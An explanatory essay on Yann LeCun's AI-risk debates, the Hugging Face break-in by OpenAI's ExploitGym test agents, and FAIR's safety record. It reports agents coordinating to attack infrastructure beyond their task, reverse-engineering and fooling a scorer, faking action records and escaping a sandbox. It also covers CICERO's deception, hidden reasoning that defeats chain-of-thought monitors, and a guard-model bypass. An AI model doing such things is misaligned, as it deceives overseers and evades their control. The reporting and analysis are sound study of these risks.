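Russell and LeCun were partly addressing different questions. Russell was right that a robot can be dangerous without a wish to dominate, and LeCun didn't really dispute this, but he doubted that anyone would build such a robot. In Russell's example, a designer can subtract a penalty *c* for pressing the button, so that the robot presses it only if *p* is greater than *c*. That works if the designer anticipated the button and made the penalty large enough. The worry is that a machine cleverer than its designers would find harmful actions they hadn't anticipated.

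### Who writes the objectives?

LeCun's most detailed answer is *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper of 2022 that sketches a different kind of AI. The system observes its surroundings and considers a sequence of actions. Its world model predicts the state *s* that each action would lead to, and a cost module scores each predicted state:

C(*s*) = IC(*s*) + TC(*s*)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which designers build in and the system cannot change. It works somewhat like pain or hunger in an animal. TC comes from a part of the system that learns to predict intrinsic costs further into the future. The system adjusts its plan to minimize the total cost over all the predicted states, takes the first step, observes the result, and repeats.

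An LLM learns from examples what answers people prefer, and it may generalise badly from them. LeCun's system would check every plan against fixed cost functions before acting, some of which he calls guardrails. In one of his examples, a kitchen robot has a rule against waving its arms while holding a knife near people. He compares writing such rules to making laws, which people have done for thousands of years.

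Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2023 in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepted that LeCun's design might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem in the intrinsic cost module. LeCun did not specify what the module should contain, and Byrnes thought the paper's rough suggestions would produce an AI that was indifferent to people and had reasons to escape their control.

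The knife rule makes the task look easier than it is. A robot's sensors can measure how fast its arm is moving and whether a person is close, but nobody knows how to write an equivalent formula for deceiving someone or taking away their freedom. The system also learns its own world model, so its designers cannot know in advance which pattern inside it will represent a person in distress. The comparison with laws is also awkward, because companies often find loopholes in them and most people who obey the law have other reasons not to hurt each other.

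When a reader asked whether this gap was basically the whole alignment problem, Byrnes agreed and said he did not think the paper made any progress on it. Another researcher was more hopeful and, in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggested changes to the design.

LeCun generally answers that alignment will be manageable, and that talk about the dangers of human-level AI is speculation until somebody has a design for it. That may be fair, but by the same standard, the claim that engineers will manage alignment is also speculation. He has given a reason to think that controllable AI is possible, but much less reason to think that the people who build the first very capable systems will know how to control them.

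### Making AI safe the way engineers made jets safe

LeCun expects AI to become safe the way jet engines did. Nobody proved the jet engine safe before building one. Engineers spent decades testing engines, finding out why they failed and improving them, and twin-engine planes now carry people across oceans. In Seoul he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. He also said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and take over.

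Bengio's objections concern the people doing the engineering. In *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he blamed companies racing for AI dominance and warned that machines with their own "preservation goals" could threaten humanity within ten years. A company in a race has a reason to skip tests that its rivals skip. Even if LeCun's guardrails work, somebody who wants to do harm can build the same system without them.

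LeCun answers concerns about misuse as Zuckerberg does, by arguing that defenders will have powerful AI too. This argument is weakest for biological attacks. The argument that progress will be gradual is a better reply to the fear of a sudden takeover, since gradual progress gives engineers time to learn from small failures. But it only helps if they notice the failures and stop to fix them, and if no failure is too large to fix.

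His comparison is also hard to reconcile with his views on regulation. Aviation regulators must approve an aircraft's design before it can carry passengers, and they can ground a whole fleet over a serious fault. LeCun could reply that an airliner is a product, while he only wants to protect research. But a company that releases the weights of a finished model makes it available to the public, which is much closer to selling an aircraft than to publishing a paper on aerodynamics.

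### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can hack. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that usually block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. It had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

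LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable" and that he had "zero concerns" about them. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test software. Some security engineers also blame the sandboxes. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that every agent could reach one shared service with network access, which he calls a classic failure of isolation.

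The evidence contradicts LeCun on what the agents had been asked to do. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the instructions allowed the agents to exploit only the intended flaw. About 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

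OpenAI (2026) first said that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had stolen solutions. The investigators found instead that the agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

In a technical report published in August, OpenAI described the incident as misaligned behavior in unusual circumstances. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The company also found that it had rewarded similar cheating during training. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, gained access to it, copied it and received a positive reward.

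LeCun's remark is therefore true only in the narrow sense that the agents did the kind of thing their training had rewarded. Russell and Byrnes had warned about just this problem. OpenAI wanted honest solutions but rewarded something slightly different, and the agents pursued that instead.

The agents' conduct fits LeCun and Zador's view of survival instincts well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. Nothing suggests that they wanted power for its own sake. But they did seek access, allies and ways to hide what they had done, because these helped them pass a test. This supports Russell's argument that an agent can pursue such subgoals without wanting to dominate.

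LeCun can reply that these were LLMs, and that a system with built-in guardrails would have behaved differently. His own design, however, has not faced a comparable test. He said in a 2023 talk that LLMs are not controllable, but later took a more relaxed position in Seoul, where he said that companies can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. For now, companies are giving LLMs more and more work.

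The incident gives some support to LeCun's faith in repeated engineering, because OpenAI responded mostly with repairs he would recommend. It isolated the models, rebuilt its systems and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI says its new monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also says the instructions and software it uses in its products can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

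OpenAI was slow to find the fault, however. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators studied contained faked records of the agents' actions. The fakes they found were small trials in which the agents tried to fool the scorer rather than people. But engineers need records they can trust to learn from failures, and an engine, unlike these agents, doesn't alter its own test results.

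Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt like more than half the way to a full AI takeover. She expected agents to be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within another six months, and feared that the next group would hide better. Her forecast assumes another jump as large as the last one, and a lot would still have to happen between a hidden operation and control of a country. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They also list their heavy reliance on AI to read the transcripts as a weakness.

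### Did LeCun change anyone's mind?

LeCun is prominent, and journalists regularly set him against Hinton and Bengio. TIME's *Yann LeCun* describes him "sparring with everyone and anyone he disagrees with". Because he shared the Turing Award, it is hard to dismiss doubts about extinction risk as ignorance of the technology.

His co-winners, however, have come to disagree with him. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and LeCun did not. Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators in September 2026. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he warned that an AI might derive subgoals that led it to get rid of people, even if nobody had built it to do harm. Russell had made a similar argument to LeCun seven years earlier. A reviewer of that exchange, in *Review of Debate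 on Instrumental Convergence*, doubted that it had significantly changed anyone's mind.

The closest thing to a direct test of LeCun's case was the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, where the audience voted before and after. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, so LeCun and Mitchell won under the debate's rules, although most of the audience still disagreed with them. The shift was small, the audience had chosen to attend, and Mitchell may have been responsible for some of the change. A commenter in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* thought that she relied more than LeCun did on the point that past fears had proved overblown.

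Surveys give a better picture of what researchers think. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those it contacted. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. It asked others for the probability that a failure to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome, and the median was 10%. People who worry about the subject may have been more likely to respond, and small changes in wording clearly affected the answers.

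AI Impacts had asked the same two questions in 2022, before ChatGPT and before Hinton and Bengio raised the alarm, and the medians were the same. LeCun may have offset their influence, or the public argument may have made little difference to researchers on either side. The figures can't show which. Other researchers did share his doubts before the argument became famous, since a quarter of respondents in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI, such as extinction, at zero.

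Other eminent sceptics seem to have reached their views independently. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan, who had been criticising AI hype since at least 2019, told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term. Cerf also writes that alarm about AI became the dominant view within a few weeks that autumn, after the Hugging Face break-in and a much-publicised resignation at Anthropic. Any broad public support LeCun had won was therefore short-lived.

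Many of LeCun's statements in 2026 were about the people giving the warnings. He told Forlini that effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk, was "super toxic", and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he said that fear of extinction was making some high-school students depressed. That is a good reason to be careful when talking to teenagers, but it doesn't show whether the fear is justified.

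Many researchers may not know the instrumental convergence argument that LeCun was answering. In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, Severin Field found that only 21% had heard of the concept, although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

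## How observers judged FAIR's safety record and its decline

A lab can earn a good safety record by doing research that makes AI safer, by being careful about what it releases, or by telling outsiders what it has built and how it tested it. FAIR did some useful safety research and was careless with at least one release. There is less evidence about how much the lab itself disclosed, because the main scorecards rate Meta as a whole, largely on models that other teams built.

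### FAIR's research and releases

FAIR worked on the safety of chatbots before most people had used one. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Emily Dinan, Jason Weston and colleagues trained a program to detect offensive messages. They paid people to write offensive messages that the program missed, retrained it on those messages, and repeated the process until it was harder to fool. Developers now test their models in much the same way, a practice called red-teaming.

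Galactica, the science model whose demo Meta withdrew after three days in 2022, came from Papers with Code, a small team that ran a website of the same name. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried the demo on subjects he knew and called it dangerous because its wrong answers sounded authoritative. The website did warn that language models make things up. LeCun responded by complaining that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it". A year later the lead author, Ross Taylor, acknowledged that the team had been overstretched and had released a base model without proper checks. A base model lacks the extra training that teaches a chatbot how to respond. The demo probably did little harm in three days, and ChatGPT also made things up when it came out, but Taylor's account describes a plain failure of care.

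CICERO, which a FAIR team presented in *Science* the same month, raised a different problem. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, so nobody can enforce a promise. A planning program predicted the other players' moves and chose CICERO's own, and a language model wrote messages to match the plan. In 40 anonymous online games, CICERO scored more than twice the human average. The researchers said they had designed it to be largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to.

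Peter Park, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues disputed this in *AI deception* (2024), using records of CICERO's games. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that they could attack. Meta replied that CICERO was purely a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy, and that the company had no plans to use the work in products.

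Meta's reply is a good answer to anyone who thought CICERO itself was dangerous, but it doesn't address whether the researchers described it accurately. One possible defence is that the planner could choose a different move after CICERO had sent an honest message, so CICERO could break a promise without having lied. That would explain a sudden change of alliance better than it explains the attack on England. Safety researchers cite the case because FAIR had tried to make an honest player, and the pressure to win seems to have undermined that effort.

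Coconut, published in December 2024 by researchers at FAIR and the University of California, San Diego, describes a way for LLMs to reason without writing out their steps. An LLM usually works through a hard problem in writing, and each token it writes becomes part of its next input. Coconut instead feeds the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, back in as the next input, and the model produces words only when it gives its answer. The team trained the model by replacing the written steps with these "continuous thoughts" a few at a time.

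The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. On a logic test that required planning ahead, the model got 97% of the answers right with the method, compared with 77.5% when it wrote out its steps, and it used less than a third as many tokens. On school maths problems, the method did worse, scoring 34% compared with 43% for written steps.

When a model reasons in written steps, people can read them and might notice it planning something harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by more than 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned that methods like Coconut could take this opportunity away. The Coconut paper was about accuracy and efficiency and did not really address that concern. It showed that some continuous thoughts could be translated back into words, so the reasoning was not completely hidden, but this is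 much harder than reading a transcript. How much would be lost also depends on whether written reasoning shows what a model is really doing. One grader for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called monitoring such reasoning "untrustworthy".

Coconut was harmless on a model as weak as GPT-2. By publishing it, FAIR made the method easier for others to adopt, but also gave safety researchers an early warning they would not have had if a company had developed it in secret.

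Meta's best-known safety tools came from outside FAIR. The company's GenAI team built Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023 as part of Purple Llama, a collection of free safety tools and tests. Llama Guard is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to label a user's message or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe under six categories, such as violence and self-harm. Developers can substitute their own rules. Purple Llama also included CyberSecEval, a set of tests in which models, including some of Meta's, complied with an average of 53% of requests to help with cyberattacks.

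These tools had weaknesses. In July 2024 a researcher at the security company Robust Intelligence found he could bypass a later addition, Prompt Guard, by putting spaces between the letters of a message. Meta worked on a fix and designed the next version to resist the trick. Developers can also leave Llama Guard out, so it is useful only to those who want a safe product.

### Why Meta's transparency score fell

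The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose, not whether their models are safe. A company gets a point for each adequate answer to 100 questions about how it builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Meta scored 60 in 2024 and 31 in 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that Meta fell from first place in 2023 to last in 2025 among the six companies scored every year.

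The researchers changed the questions substantially for 2025, which may explain part of the fall. They asked more about how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. But on the same new questions, Amazon lost only 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6 and OpenAI 14. Unless the new questions suited Meta especially badly, they do not account for most of its 29-point loss.

Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which scores Llama 4, gave Meta 5 of the 20 points for training data. Meta disclosed, for example, that it had used public posts from Facebook and Instagram, but not which public data sets it had used or how it had filtered them. The scoring can be strict. Meta lost the point for energy use because it gave the power of its chips in watts and the hours they ran, but not the total. Readers can multiply the two figures to get roughly 5,200 megawatt-hours, but they have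 no similar way to work out the missing data sources.

Scores varied widely among companies that release their models' weights. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 30. FAIR had listed the data sources for the first LLaMA, and GenAI built Llama 4, but the loss of FAIR's habits doesn't explain Meta's fall very well. Meta had already stopped naming its data sets with Llama 2, the model for which it ranked first in 2023.

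### Meta's safety grades

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices more broadly. It gave Meta a D in winter 2025 and a D+ in summer 2026. Meta's average score in summer 2026 was 1.32, where an A is worth 4, which placed it fourth of nine companies. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+.

For the summer edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. They used company documents, research papers, test results, news reports and a questionnaire, which Meta completed. They could not check most of what the companies told them. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, each deciding how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

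Meta got an F for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The staff found no such plan, although some reviewers welcomed signs that Meta had begun to engage with the subject. The staff also counted research papers since 2023 that were relevant to extreme risks, and found 9 from Meta, 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. The count excludes FAIR's earlier work on offensive messages. The staff also found that Meta had no grants or mentoring programme for outside safety researchers. They credited several Chinese companies and Mistral with giving researchers deep access through open weights, but did not give Meta the same credit for Llama, which outsiders had studied for years.

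The panel was not neutral about extinction risk. Its members included Stuart Russell, who had argued with LeCun about the coffee robot, and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 extinction statement that LeCun did not sign. A reader who agrees with LeCun may therefore give little weight to the F. The D- for current harms is harder to dismiss because it rests partly on tests of how Meta's models behave. One reviewer also cited sexual chatbots and a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Those cases concern Meta's products, and there is no sign that FAIR was responsible.

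Meta's highest grade was a C-, for its safety framework, which sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Meta promised a framework at the Seoul summit and published its first in February 2025, covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Under the framework, Meta would not release a model that reached the "high" threshold and would stop developing one that reached the "critical" threshold.

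The second version, from April 2026, covers more dangers, including the loss of human control over AI, but weakens those commitments. Meta also promises to report on the risks of each major release, open or closed, and to describe how each model should behave, including that it should accept being shut down. But according to the Future of Life Institute, Meta replaced "Stop" at the critical threshold with "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" at the high threshold with "Deploy with mitigations".

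The change is defensible, because stopping may be unnecessary if safeguards reduce a danger enough, and a company under pressure might ignore a rule that was too rigid. But someone must judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and Meta has largely left that judgement to itself. The framework provides for no audit and does not specify whether the board can block a release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also weakened their promises to pause.

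### How the lab shrank

FAIR had been losing influence since 2022, when Meta moved it into Reality Labs, the division for virtual and augmented reality. Many researchers left, according to *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025). The first LLaMA brought the lab renewed attention, but many of the people who built the model soon left too, after a fight over computing power with another Meta team, whose rival model the company later abandoned. In January 2024 Meta put FAIR and GenAI into a single group, which a former FAIR leader called a "blow".

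On 1 April 2025, days before the release of Llama 4, Joelle Pineau announced that she would leave at the end of May. She wrote in a post that it was time to "create space for others to pursue the work" (quoted in Associated Press, *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach*, 2025). Rob Fergus, who had helped LeCun start FAIR, returned from Google DeepMind to run it.

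In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs at Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), which by then included FAIR. The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams but spared TBD Lab, the new group building Meta's most advanced models. Alexandr Wang, the head of MSL, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Yuandong Tian, who co-wrote Coconut, lost his job along with several members of his team.

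LeCun announced his own departure in November. His new company, AMI Labs, is based in Paris and builds systems around world models, the approach he prefers to LLMs. AMI stands for advanced machine intelligence, the name he had used in April for the long-term goal he wanted FAIR to pursue.

### A slow death or a new beginning?

That spring, Goldman had spoken to seven former Meta employees. One said FAIR had been "dying a slow death", and other former members of the lab largely agreed. They said that researchers could once pitch a project to a manager and just do it, but that Meta now favoured work that led to products and gave FAIR less computing power than the generative AI teams. Meta would not comment on how it divided its computing power.

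LeCun called it "more like a new beginning". He argued that with GenAI handling products, FAIR could return to long-term research. Pineau also said support for exploratory research at Meta remained strong.

Others thought the change was natural or even welcome. William Falcon, who did some of his doctoral research at FAIR, described its best years as a honeymoon period and the return to products as a natural evolution. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer whose team the company laid off in 2022, said it would be "great if FAIR disappears". He thought companies should fund basic research at universities and keep their own labs close to their products. One former FAIR researcher expected exploratory research to become popular again.

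The former employees' gloom might partly reflect their having left, while LeCun was temporarily running the lab and had reason to defend it. Later events support the former employees. Within eight months Meta had cut jobs at FAIR and LeCun had decided to leave. Falcon may still be right that this happens to most industrial labs, since Google also merged its two main AI research groups and directed them toward products. Meijer's view is harder to assess. Llama 4's disappointing results weaken the case for concentrating on products, but one model isn't enough to settle whether basic research belongs inside a company.

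When the people Goldman quotes discussed FAIR's decline, they talked about computing power, academic freedom and products, and none of them connected it with safety. At OpenAI, by contrast, Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of future AI, resigned in 2024 and said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". FAIR's researchers mostly saw themselves as scientists, and few had joined to prevent an AI catastrophe.

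The scorecards don't establish a connection either. Meta's safety grade rose slightly after the job cuts and LeCun's departure. Wan and colleagues mention that Meta had dramatically reorganised, but do not blame this for its lower transparency score. The decline may still have harmed safety, because researchers outside Meta could examine what FAIR published, including its mistakes. If the remaining work moves into teams that publish less, outsiders will learn about future projects like CICERO or Coconut later, or not at all.

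### FAIR and safety work at Meta in 2026

FAIR is still a research group within MSL, but it has lost its founder, many of its best-known researchers and responsibility for Meta's main language models. PyTorch, its most widely used tool, has belonged to an independent foundation since 2022. Teams outside FAIR handle safety work on new models. When the Future of Life Institute asked Meta about its safety teams, the company named an AI security team and an MSL team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment.

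In June 2026 Meta tried to strengthen that work by hiring Dawn Song, a computer security professor at Berkeley, as vice president of AI research. Pineau had held a similar title, but Song's post was in MSL, where she reported to Nat Friedman, one of its leaders. According to 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, a Chinese report on the appointment, she brought colleagues from Virtue AI, a start-up she had co-founded, including fellow founders Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo. Virtue AI attacked its customers' AI agents to find their weaknesses and built controls to restrain them while they ran. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, reports that Song also wanted agents to be "economically valuable".

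The arrangement lasted about four months. On 2 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from the start-up. A Meta spokesperson blamed clashing work styles and said MSL remained focused on safety, alignment and the risks of the most advanced models. A Korean report by 전 (2026), *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*, lists Song among the June recruits but does not say outright whether she was among those who left.
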